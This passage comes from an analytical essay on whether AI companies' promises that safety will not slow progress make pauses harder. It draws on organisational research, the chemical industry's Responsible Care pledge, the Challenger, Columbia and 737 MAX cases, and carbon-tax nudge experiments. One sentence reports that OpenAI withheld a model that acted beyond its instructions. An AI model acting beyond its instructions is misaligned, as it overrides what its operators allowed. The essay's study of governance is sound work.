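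OpenAI's two decisions in September allow a rough comparison. The company released Astra after telling customers to expect new models soon. A few weeks later it withheld GPT-6.1, for which it seems to have made no such public promise. This is the pattern the claim predicts, but OpenAI also judged that Astra's safeguards were adequate and that GPT-6.1's behaviour was not. That difference could explain both decisions by itself.

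Concern for their reputation should make companies more reluctant to postpone launches they have announced than work outsiders don't know about. Most of the known delays affected unannounced work. The public had no date for Anthropic's training run, and GPT-6.1's October launch seems to have been an internal plan. This is weak support for the idea that a public promise makes delay harder, because postponing something customers weren't expecting also disappoints fewer of them, even if the company has never promised that safety will cause no delay.

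The delays of 2026 were also short. Lifland's group estimated that a six-week delay to one training run sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both companies continued their smaller-scale research, and neither stopped long enough to lose its place in the race. The longest hold in the table dates from 2022, when Anthropic was a much smaller company, and it ended when competitors caught up. These cases show that developers will accept delays of several weeks even in a close race, but not what they would do if a safety problem took a year to fix.

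Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the short term, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot see. The same is presumably true of other developers, which makes any count of delays unreliable. Suppose that managers at one company considered thirty delays in a year, accepted five and announced four. The public would see four delays and none of the twenty-five refusals, so it could not tell if a promise of no delay had caused ten of those refusals.

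Outsiders also cannot know what would have happened after a different message. OpenAI might have held its largest run for two months if Altman had said nothing about upcoming launches, or it might have restarted on the same day. The outside evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could help because they have access similar to an employee's. They could record each time somebody proposes a delay, what the managers decide, and whether anyone objects that the company has already promised a date.

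## Research on organisations that promise safety under pressure to deliver

Outsiders rarely see the delays that managers at an AI company considered and rejected. Researchers have had better access to town councils, chemical plants and the American space programme, where people also promised safety while under pressure to deliver something else. They studied what happens to a safety commitment when it gets in the way of work, though not specifically promises that safety would not slow progress. Some accident investigators could also trace how a promise about dates or costs affected the people judging danger.

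### Formal policies and daily work

Many organisations have elaborate rules and departments that seem to have little influence on what their staff do. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt such structures partly because the law, the public and the professions regard them as proper, and not only to make complex work efficient, which was the usual explanation. A company with a safety programme looks responsible and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the programme makes anything safer.

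Accepted rules can interfere with an organisation's work. Meyer and Rowan give the example of a safety inspector who holds up an organisation's dealings with others for an intolerably long time. The organisation could reject the rules, but it would lose support. It could admit that the rules don't suit its work, or promise to reform them, but either would discredit its existing rules. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually resolve the conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting the work proceed separately. Managers delegate to professionals without checking closely, state their goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures that would show whether the structure works. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspection becomes a ceremony, and boards and government agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

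This can happen without anyone lying, because people assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that assumption might be the most reasonable way to get good work out of people.

Decoupling would let an AI company publish a demanding safety framework and also assure investors that safety will not slow it down. These promises conflict only if the framework affects the schedule. But the company could instead decouple its no-slowdown promise, which is also a public declaration, by promising speed and quietly postponing a training run.

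If a company can't keep both promises, which one it breaks probably depends on what outsiders can check. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers inspect closely when they can easily judge what an organisation produces, and rely on confidence in the organisation when they can't, as with schools and research units. Customers know within a day whether a new AI model has been released and how well it writes code, but few people outside the company can tell how close the model came to helping someone build a weapon. The company would therefore find it harder to break its promise about speed than its promise about safety.

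### Talk as a substitute for action

In *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, Brunsson (1986) drew on studies of Swedish local government to explain how organisations handle conflicting demands. An organisation produces talk, decisions and products, and can use each to satisfy different people. Brunsson called this hypocrisy and considered it a normal way to keep the support of groups that want incompatible things.

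In one city, voters wanted many new buildings but the council could afford only one. Before an election, the leading politicians ranked 44 projects, put a school first and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The budget a month later left it out and included four other projects. The following year, the city built one of those four, a new town hall. According to Brunsson, in less than a year supporters of many different projects had heard a speech or seen a vote in their favour.

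Brunsson later turned this into a general rule, in which talk in one direction compensates for action in the other. Applied to AI, the rule contradicts the claim that a no-slowdown promise makes pausing harder. A chief executive who constantly talks about speed could delay more easily, because investors would not suspect the company of losing its ambition. In Brunsson's political examples, socialist governments often find it easier than conservative ones to hold down wages, and the most extensive socialisation of Swedish industry came under a liberal government. By the same rule, a company that calls for slower progress could find it easier to continue at full speed, since its statements would already have satisfied some of the people who wanted it to stop.

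The delays of 2026 are mixed evidence for Brunsson's account. As it would predict, OpenAI told customers to expect new models soon while it paused some of its training. But the account would not predict that Anthropic would delay a training run after its chief executive called for slower progress. A sceptic could reply that a delay of only six weeks is closer to talk than to action.

An organisation can be inconsistent even if no individual in it is. In a town that Brunsson called Runtown, the council debated in public, while the smaller executive met in private and tried to agree. Some politicians voted for a measure in the executive and against it in the council, because they thought the council existed to display disagreement. At an AI company, safety researchers could publish warnings while product managers keep to their launch dates, with each group sincerely doing its job.

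Brunsson also found that when politicians decided first and told officials to act, the officials had strong means of resisting, and often little happened. Officials usually did act when they wanted to do something themselves and asked the politicians to approve it. A pause required by a safety framework begins like the first case. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was closer to the second, because the company stopped some training when it suspected that its model had reached the threshold, and confirmed this weeks later. No rule required Anthropic's delay that autumn. If the pattern holds outside Swedish local government, whether a developer pauses depends more on the wishes of the people running the training programme than on the text of any policy.

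These people may have their own reasons to carry on. Brunsson thought that organisations get difficult things done by considering few alternatives, dwelling on the benefits and discouraging criticism. This creates enthusiasm but also makes people slower to notice that they should change course. A company coordinating thousands of people and chips to train a frontier model probably needs some of that enthusiasm, and it would be reluctant to stop even if it had never promised anyone fast progress.

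### When talk changes practice

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, three scholars based in Denmark, have argued for many years that Brunsson's view is too pessimistic. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), on corporate social responsibility (CSR), they defend companies that describe themselves as better than they are yet. They argue that such descriptions can help a company change even when it does not fully live up to them. In *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), they accept that hypocrisy is normal and sometimes unavoidable, but object that Brunsson looks mainly at the short run. Over several years, they argue, critics can use an ambitious statement to hold the company to what it said.

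The best example in *Talk-action Dynamics* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2021) is Shell. The company's idealised statements about sustainable development drew it into discussions with its critics, and it eventually revised some of its practices. According to the same paper, BP's slogan "Beyond Petroleum" inspired parodies and increased the pressure on the company to phase out fossil fuels.

Stated aspirations can also fail to change practice. Several chocolate manufacturers have declared their support for ending child slavery, yet child labour still keeps West African cocoa cheap. Christensen and colleagues think that aspirations change practice when people inside and outside the company take them seriously and demand that the company act on them. Those people also have to tolerate a gap between words and actions for a while, because a company accused of hypocrisy whenever it falls short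 has little reason to announce ambitious goals.

Vague goals are harder to follow up on. They attract people who would disagree about a precise goal, and the company can later say it meant something easier. However, Christensen and colleagues note that listeners may treat even a vague statement as a promise. Employees can be the most demanding listeners. *When Aspirational Talk Backfires* describes an award-winning cosmetics company whose high aspirations raised its employees' moral expectations, so some saw hypocrisy when the company fell short of them. The anger over Anthropic's revised policy, which dropped its commitment to pause, suggests that the same can happen with AI safety.

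The evidence on both sides comes mostly from cases that researchers chose to illustrate a point. Nobody has matched Shell with an oil company that said nothing and compared what the two did next. Still, both accounts could be right under different conditions. Talk would replace action when it satisfies an audience that cannot see what happens afterwards, and would lead to action when a persistent audience can check the results and the company can reach the goal in stages.

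The calls to pace AI in the summer of 2026 met some of the second set of conditions, because critics pressed the companies to do what they had said, and OpenAI soon paused some training. A promise not to slow progress could also gain force if people press a company to keep it. An investor can ask at every quarterly meeting whether the next model is on time, and a manager who has said yes several times will find it awkward to announce a delay.

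### The chemical industry's voluntary pledge

Researchers have tested one voluntary safety pledge with data from thousands of plants. The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 per cent in a decade. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

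The codes listed what companies had to work on but did not specify the results they had to achieve. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could decide by how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and the association told them to "move at the pace that's right for them". When King and Lenox examined the programme's first years in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

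King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants report their emissions. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these firms were members, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each type of plant in each year, they estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored every plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

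Firms were more likely to join if they were dirtier, larger or better known. After joining, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and the industry improved faster after 1990 than before. But members improved no faster than they had before the programme began.

King and Lenox did not conclude that membership made firms worse. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, or made the easy improvements early. The safer conclusion is that the pledge did not make members improve faster than other firms.

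Firms choose whether to join the programme, so comparing members with non-members can confuse its effect with existing differences between the firms. A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), addressed this by using factors that influence membership but should not otherwise influence a plant's pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the programme existed. In data from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, it found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Average pollution in the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of reductions.

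In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents. Either figure would be a real benefit, but the estimate depends heavily on the method.

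Members may have done better on accidents because an explosion destroys the company's plant, injures its workers and makes the news. A steady release of chemicals mostly harms other people, few of whom notice it. If this explanation is right, a voluntary AI safety pledge should work best against problems that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, and worst against a small chance of a catastrophe whose victims are mostly strangers. A pause would matter most in cases of the second kind.

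Outside checks might have strengthened the pledge. King, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, writes that the industry responded to the criticism by adding independent verification and a way to discipline members, and that later evidence looked better. But *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which compares 1,460 plants before and after certification became compulsory in 2005, finds no statistically significant effect on accidents. Research on voluntary pollution programmes in general is also divided, with studies cited by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) finding them effective, ineffective and counterproductive.

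The nuclear industry is a more encouraging case. Its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could take its concerns to the government regulator. King and Lenox report that it had done so twice, and that in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Nuclear companies also faced less competition because of regulation. The case shows that an industry body can help stop operations when a regulator has the power to order it and competitors cannot quickly take the company's customers. Most outside evaluators at AI companies cannot take their concerns to a regulator with that power.

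Responsible Care was a promise of safety that let members set their own pace. It is evidence that an undemanding pledge can leave practice largely unchanged. Because no study has compared it with an identical programme that warned members to expect delays, it is only indirect evidence about whether the reassurance over pace was the cause.

### Policies that promise zero accidents

Some British construction companies promise that nobody will be hurt on their sites. *UK construction safety: a zero paradox?* (Sherratt and Dainty, 2017) compared serious accidents from 2011 to 2015 at large firms with and without such "zero" policies. Workers on projects with a zero policy appeared slightly more likely to die or suffer a life-changing injury.

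Policies of zero accidents could do harm by discouraging people from reporting problems. If a site displays the number of days since its last accident, a worker with a minor injury has a reason to hide it, and managers lose a warning about something that could kill the next person. An AI company that promised never to delay for safety would give its staff a similar reason not to report a doubtful test result, since even one delay would break the promise. A company that expected two or three short delays a year could take one without embarrassment.

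Sherratt and Dainty rightly advised readers to treat the result with caution. Deaths on large sites are rare. If two equally safe groups of firms, with the same number of workers, had eight deaths between them, chance alone would produce a split of six to two, or a more uneven one, about 29 per cent of the time. The firms also chose their own policies. A company might adopt a zero policy because it does dangerous work or has had a bad year, and the policy would then be associated with accidents it did not cause. The study is a reason to doubt that absolute promises make sites safer, but it is weak evidence that such promises make sites more dangerous.

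### How a launch schedule changed the evidence

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the best-documented case of a schedule influencing judgments about danger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case using the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the decision to launch.

NASA had presented the shuttle as a routine and economical way to reach space. It planned to fly 24 missions a year by 1990 but flew only nine in 1985. Each solid rocket booster had rubber O-rings between its segments to hold in the hot gas. Under the design, the gas was not supposed to damage these rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one.

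In Vaughan's account, people repeatedly responded to such findings in the same sequence. They noticed a sign of danger and officially recorded that the risk had risen. They then reviewed the evidence. Tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal, and there was a second ring behind it as a backup, so they officially accepted the risk and the shuttle flew. When it returned safely, they treated its return as evidence for accepting slightly worse damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people come to regard a departure from their own standard as normal because nothing terrible has followed it.

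On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters, argued against launching the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared that the boosters' O-rings would not seal in the cold. They recommended waiting until the rings would be at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit, their temperature on the coldest previous launch. A NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred and withdrew the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

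The flight history contained the evidence the engineers needed. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted damage on all four flights with ring temperatures of 63 degrees or lower, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. That evening's discussion concentrated on flights with damage, and because these included both warm and cold launches, the link to temperature was hard to see. Under the usual rule, doubt about the seals would have been enough to delay the launch. But by that evening, according to Barkett and colleagues, the people who wanted to wait had to prove that launching was unsafe. Repeated schedule delays had helped to shift the burden of proof, and each safe return had made the next approval easier.

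Vaughan found that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because years of pressure and successful flights had already influenced what they regarded as a danger. They did not weigh the harm that a delay would prevent against the consequences of breaking a promise, as in the calculation described earlier. If a no-slowdown promise works in the same way as that pressure, managers could sincerely testify that it played no part in their decision, and the minutes of their meetings would contain no evidence that it did.

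NASA repeated much of this in 2003. For years, foam insulation had been falling from the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the orbiter, although the design did not allow for it. The agency had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. It had also promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers received a screensaver that counted down to that date.

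The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) traced how that date affected the handling of the foam. In October 2002, a large piece broke off and struck one of the boosters. Managers could have classified this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve it before flying again. Instead they assigned a study, and its deadline was later moved to after Columbia's next mission. Columbia flew in January, and a similar piece of foam hit its left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them, partly because nobody could show that the photographs were necessary without first having them. During the flight, managers discussed the foam largely as something that might delay later missions. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

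In this case, a promised date plausibly influenced how people classified a warning, and the classification determined whether they had to stop. An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides whether an odd test result means a model has crossed a threshold or only calls for more study.

But the same shuttle programme could stop. In the summer of 2002, with the station deadline already in place, NASA grounded the whole fleet for several months after inspectors found small cracks in metal liners inside the fuel lines. NASA had also postponed Challenger's last launch several times because of weather and technical problems. Managers under schedule pressure would still delay for a defect they could see and agree about. The pressure seems to have affected how they responded to ambiguous signs of danger that earlier flights had survived.

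A promise about cost may have done similar damage at Boeing. Barkett and colleagues explain that Boeing responded to a new Airbus model by modifying its existing 737, partly so that airlines would not have to pay for simulator training. It had offered Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Heavier engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. During development, engineers gave the software more power and let it rely on a single sensor, and at each step someone judged the change acceptable. Two crashes of the plane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

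The rebate resembles the forfeit in Schelling's example of the house buyer. It gave Boeing a financial reason to conclude that the software was too minor for pilots to need much training. Boeing had also made something close to a no-slowdown promise, that pilots could fly the new aircraft safely without the usual training. Competition with Airbus explains both the promise and the haste, so the case cannot show how much the promise added to the haste.

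All these histories also begin with a disaster, because launches that are approved under pressure and go well don't get 250-page investigations. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in every industry it covered, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. This suggests the process is common. If it also occurs in organisations that never have a serious accident, finding it at an AI company would be little help in judging how much danger the company is in.

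### Giving up output before danger is certain

After the Columbia accident, the safety researcher David Woods used the term *sacrifice decision* for the choice NASA had failed to make. An organisation makes a sacrifice decision when it gives up some output to protect safety before anyone knows whether the danger is real. These decisions are hard because a missed deadline is immediate and certain, while safety is a long-term goal that seems secure on most days.

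Such delays also look foolish afterwards. In the earlier invented example, a six-week delay was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. Managers who delayed 1,000 times at that threshold would prevent about three disasters. On the other 997 occasions, there would have been no disaster anyway, and colleagues could complain that the company had wasted six weeks. Woods, however, argued that an organisation whose delays always turn out to have been necessary is probably taking more risk than it realises, because it waits until the danger is obvious.

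A no-slowdown promise therefore most damages sacrifice decisions, which managers make before they have overwhelming evidence. Managers who have such evidence can use it to explain why they broke the promise. OpenAI's pause in August 2026, which was based on a suspicion, and Anthropic's autumn delay were both sacrifice decisions.

Some industries try to make stopping easier by giving every worker the authority to stop work, but formal authority is not enough. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this authority in April 2010. A pressure test indicated that the well was not sealed, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the reading and carried on. The explosion that followed killed 11 people. The crew could have made this mistake even if no one was afraid to stop the job, because people who think they have explained a warning see no reason to stop.

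Fear and loyalty also affect whether workers stop a job for safety. Weber and colleagues (2018) studied what helps or hinders workers in making that decision, and took their title from a worker's remark, *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*. Employees may have a written right to stop work but otherwise be rewarded for finishing it.

Toyota gives assembly-line workers a more usable authority to stop work. A worker who notices a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car leaves the workstation. People pull the cord often, so pulling it is not seen as an accusation or a crisis. Most stops in AI development would be far more expensive, but a company could still practise with small ones, such as pausing a training run for a day whenever an alert goes unexplained. It would also learn, long before an important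 decision, whether a no-slowdown promise had made staff reluctant to stop.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that the conditions that preceded these disasters are all present at frontier AI companies. Competition makes safety tests look like obstacles, so people who want caution have to justify it. Each model released without a catastrophe makes the next release seem safer. Safety researchers' findings may never influence the managers who decide on a launch. The companies also write and apply most of the rules meant to restrain them, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the certification work for their regulator.

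They conclude that a company can complete every step in its safety process and still drift into danger. Their main remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company has to show a model is safe before moving to each new stage. The people with authority to stop should also not report to the people responsible for shipping. Under a new rule at OpenAI, any one of several senior leaders can veto a training run, which partly addresses these concerns, although those leaders still work for the company.

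The comparison is weakest on the technical side. NASA's engineers knew which part might fail and how, and they could take a booster apart after each flight, measure the erosion and compare it with the previous flight's. AI developers often cannot say what a failure would look like, let alone measure how close they came to one. Barkett and colleagues think this increases the danger of drift, because problems that nobody can see go uncorrected. It also makes drift harder to identify. Vaughan could show that NASA departed from its own standard, since the design did not allow the rings to erode at all. AI is a young field with few settled standards, so a company that changes a threshold may be accepting more risk or correcting a bad guess.

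AI companies also talk about danger far more than NASA or Boeing did. Their executives publicly warn of catastrophe, and their staff know the history of Challenger. That awareness may not protect them, since NASA's staff also knew about Challenger when Columbia flew. But OpenAI's response to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 does not look like normalisation. OpenAI paused some of its training and later withheld a model that acted beyond its instructions, whereas a company that had come to accept such behaviour would have logged the attack and carried on.

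Competition is the other large difference. NASA had no close rival that would fly its missions if it stopped. After Challenger it grounded the shuttle for 32 months, and when it resumed it was still the only American organisation that could launch astronauts. A frontier AI company that stopped for 32 months would probably lose its customers, staff and influence over the technology.

The shuttle programme is more useful for understanding what promises can do than for predicting how AI companies will behave, because NASA had no close rival forcing the pace. Much of the pressure on NASA came from dates and flight rates that it had itself announced to Congress and the public, and those commitments helped to change how people judged evidence. AI companies face pressure from competitors as well as from their own promises. If a company dropped the promise that safety will not slow progress, it would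 still face competition, and its judgement of evidence might change in the same way, either more slowly or at about the same speed.

Barkett and colleagues admit that the evidence so far is consistent with drift but also with companies learning under difficult conditions. They propose telling these apart by checking whether companies revise their safety frameworks after getting new information about safety, which would suggest learning, or after a competitor makes a move, which would suggest drift. OpenAI's stricter rules of September 2026 came after a security incident, which fits learning. Anthropic cited what rivals might do when it revised its policy in February 2026, which fits drift better, though it also said that experience had shown its thresholds to be ambiguous. A rival's new model is both a competitive move and a source of information about what AI can do, so researchers would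 need many more revisions than the industry has yet produced to separate learning from drift.

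## Experiments and surveys on costly and painless measures

Accident investigators can rarely tell what managers would have done if nobody had promised anything. Experimenters can estimate this better because they randomly assign who gets an easy option. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate policy, where the costly measure is usually a tax, and most participants were members of the public.

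### A carbon tax with and without an easy alternative

In 2019, David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published the six experiments that come closest to testing the idea. They concern nudges, which steer people's choices at almost no cost and without forbidding anything. For example, an employer uses a nudge when it enrols staff in a pension scheme they are free to leave. In *The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the three researchers report finding no research to support either side of a decade-long argument among scholars about whether people treat nudges as a substitute for taxes and rules.

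In the first experiment, 201 participants read about two ways of cutting carbon emissions. One was a nudge, in which electricity companies would put customers on a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The other was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon. Participants then imagined that they were policymakers. Half could either introduce the tax or do nothing, and 70 per cent of them introduced it. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 per cent of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge.

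Participants could have the nudge without giving up the tax, so the fall in support for the tax is more informative than a simple preference for the cheaper policy would be. But the experiment was small, and the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 29 percentage points. When the researchers repeated it with 401 people, support fell only from 72 to 63 per cent. If the nudge had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 7 per cent of the time (p = 0.069), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

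The later experiments varied the wording, the order of the questions and the people who answered them:

| Comparison | People compared | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Direct repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat that stressed the cost of the tax | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Green energy nudge, cost stressed | 402 | 45% | 26% |
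| Unrelated pension nudge, cost stressed | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Questions in a different order | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Policy-school alumni, different order | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Last experiment, different order | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The nudge about retirement savings did not change support for the tax, so people were not simply objecting to introducing two policies at once. The effect also appeared outside climate policy. When people first decided on a pension nudge, their support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, fell from 59 to 41 per cent. Support for the nudges hardly changed with the order of the questions.

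The alumni are the most relevant participants for a question about executives. Hagmann and colleagues wrote to 4,455 graduates of a school of public policy, and 641 completed the survey. Most had a master's degree, and more than half had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Even among those with such experience, support for the carbon tax was 73 per cent when they considered it first and 55 per cent when they considered the nudge first. The alumni also rated the nudge as slightly more effective than the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. Only one in seven of the people contacted replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

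The size of the effect is uncertain. The green energy nudge reduced support by 8 points in one comparison and 19 in another, although the two were nearly identical and both stressed the cost of the tax. With groups of this size, chance could explain that difference.

In the last experiment, the researchers tried to remove the effect by telling some participants that the nudge would do little, because most carbon emissions come from other sources. Support for the tax was then 72 per cent, about the same as when people considered the tax first, and support for the nudge barely changed. Hagmann and colleagues think nudges reduce support for taxes by giving people hope of a cheap solution. That would explain why telling participants how little the nudge would do restored support for the tax.

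A company that announces a safety test that causes no delay is offering something like a nudge. It could add that the test will miss some dangers and that the company may still have to stop. If the public reacts to AI as these participants did to carbon, this warning would protect support for a pause without reducing support for the test. A promise that safety will never slow progress would weaken support for a pause, because it implies that the painless measure is enough. None of the participants heard a claim that strong, so these experiments may understate the effect of such a promise.

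These experiments may also overstate the effect. Participants made hypothetical decisions within a few minutes of reading about the nudge. A year or more may pass between a company's promise that safety will not slow progress and a decision about pausing, and by then the first impression could have faded or become a habit.

### What candour about cost does to support

One result complicates the view that supporters of a pause should simply be frank about its costs. In the repeat of the first experiment, half the participants read a description of the tax that stressed how much it would raise the price of transport, heating, electricity and other goods. This description reduced support by 26 points, from 72 to 46 per cent, while the nudge had reduced it by only about 8 points.

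Support for the tax was 63 per cent among people who read the milder description and could choose the nudge, and 46 per cent among those who read the painful description and had no alternative. By analogy, a campaigner who kept warning that a pause would be expensive might lose more support than a rival gained by offering a painless test.

Not mentioning a measure's cost can help only until people notice it. People who approve of a carbon tax without thinking about fuel prices will think about them at the petrol station. Similarly, if a company is about to pause, its investors and customers will hear what the pause will cost, probably from people who oppose it. The levels of support when the tax was described as painful, 46 and 38 per cent, may therefore better indicate how people will respond when the decision is made. The nudge still lowered support by about 8 points under that description,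 though with 399 people the researchers could not rule out chance.

Offsetting the cost of the carbon tax worked better than staying silent about that cost. When participants read that revenue from the tax could reduce other taxes, 73 per cent supported it, even though they had considered the nudge first. A developer could similarly reduce the cost of a pause by continuing to sell its current models, or by giving customers the computing power it takes away from research, as Larsen and Dean propose. It could then speak honestly about the cost because the cost would be lower.

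### When an easy measure helps a costly one

Raimi (2021) reviews the wider evidence in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* and concludes that crowding out is often small and that campaigners can avoid it. In one experiment, encouraging college students to recycle plastic weakened their support for a fund to protect nature on campus. In another, crowding out was strongest among people who thought that voluntary energy savings alone were making enough progress.

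Other studies found that one environmental action made people more willing to take the next. According to Raimi, this happens most when the two actions are alike, such as buying efficient light bulbs and then efficient appliances. People's reason for the first action also matters. Appeals to save energy to help the environment can increase support for environmental policy, but appeals to save energy to save money can reduce that support or leave it unchanged.

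Raimi advises promoting actions that resemble the desired policy. This seems to conflict with the carbon tax experiments, where only a nudge aimed at the same problem reduced support for the tax. Both can be right if a related measure raises support for further steps when people see it as a first step and lowers it when they see it as the whole solution. If so, a company would better prepare its audience for a pause by introducing a test as the start of an effort to control dangerous models than by recommending it as good for sales. But most of this research compares one household action with another, so applying it even to policies involves some guesswork.

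Researchers have a similar worry about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate, for instance by injecting cooling particles into the atmosphere. People who learn about it may feel less threatened by climate change or less determined to cut emissions. Researchers have discussed this danger far more than they have tested it. Raimi reports that telling people geoengineering cannot solve climate change alone reduces or eliminates the effect. The argument that more capable models will themselves make AI safe is similar, because it also uses a future technology as a reason to avoid restraint now. Someone who accepts this argument could still support a pause after hearing that the technology might arrive too late.

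Governments and companies might also try to make a costly measure acceptable by packaging it with a popular one. Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl (2023) tested this in *Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?*, in which 1,641 participants played a market game for real money in groups of three. Each player could buy up to six units of an imaginary good for 40 tokens apiece. The first unit was worth 130 tokens to the buyer, and each further unit was worth 20 less than the one before. But each unit bought cost the other two players 20 tokens each.

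A player seeking only personal profit would buy five units, since the fifth was still worth 50. If all three did so, each would get 50 tokens, but if they all stopped at three units, each would get 90. The players could vote for a policy that made stopping at three worthwhile, either a tax on buying, a subsidy for not buying, or a mixture of the two. The experimenters set the payments so that the same behaviour earned the same amount under every version.

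Players preferred the subsidy to the tax, and their support for a mixture was the average of their support for its parts. If 40 per cent backed a tax and 60 per cent a subsidy, for example, about half would back an equal mixture. Adding the subsidy did not make players like the tax more. They expected the tax to be more effective, but this did not lead them to vote for it.

The game resembles an industry-wide pause more than a company stopping alone, because the winning policy applied to all three players. Its results give little support to the idea that a painless measure makes the costly one beside it more popular. Earlier studies found more support for it. Andreassen and colleagues describe an experiment by Fesenfeld (2022) in which a large tax increase made Americans 27 points less likely to choose a simple policy proposal, but only 18 points less likely to choose one with several other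 measures in it. Those other measures had no explicit cost, which may be why they helped.

### Experiments with messages about AI

A limited search found no experiment that told some people, chosen at random, that AI safety will not slow progress and then measured all participants' support for pausing AI. Researchers have mostly tested which dangers motivate people to act.

The British organisation Social Change Lab ran one of the largest of these trials. Its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, envisaged experiments with eight conditions. The 2026 trial randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms, eleven in all, and then measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental damage scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The index ranks the topics, and its scores are not percentages of people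 who would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test with 1,063 respondents that also found existential risk the least mobilising subject, though in this test jobs and children were the most effective. In both studies, the danger that researchers most often give as a reason for a long pause is the one that least moves the public to act. Support for a pause could therefore be widespread but weak, and a reassuring promise could stop people from campaigning for one without changing many minds.

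The Social Change Lab trial also found that anger, but not anxiety, predicted action. Reading about AI in warfare made people more worried about extinction than reading about extinction did. These findings suggest that a no-slowdown promise might affect the public by making people less angry without making them less worried, but no one in the trial read such a promise.

Other experiments have tested whether attention to one AI danger reduces concern about another. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, from Neuroscience News, reports that researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI. Stories of future catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe without distracting people from present harms such as bias and disinformation. This is a clear null result, but it concerns only worry, and someone can worry about two dangers without being willing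 to give anything up to address either.

Messages can also change support for regulation. In an online experiment by Brodeur, negative information about AI's environmental impact increased that support. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about AI and jobs among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded both their stated policy preferences and whether they signed petitions on Change.org. Tests of a no-slowdown promise should also record actions, because telling a researcher that AI should pause requires no sacrifice.

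### How a rival option changes answers about a ban

In a more relevant survey from June 2026, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 1,007 likely American voters chose between pairs of policies. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 per cent to 21.

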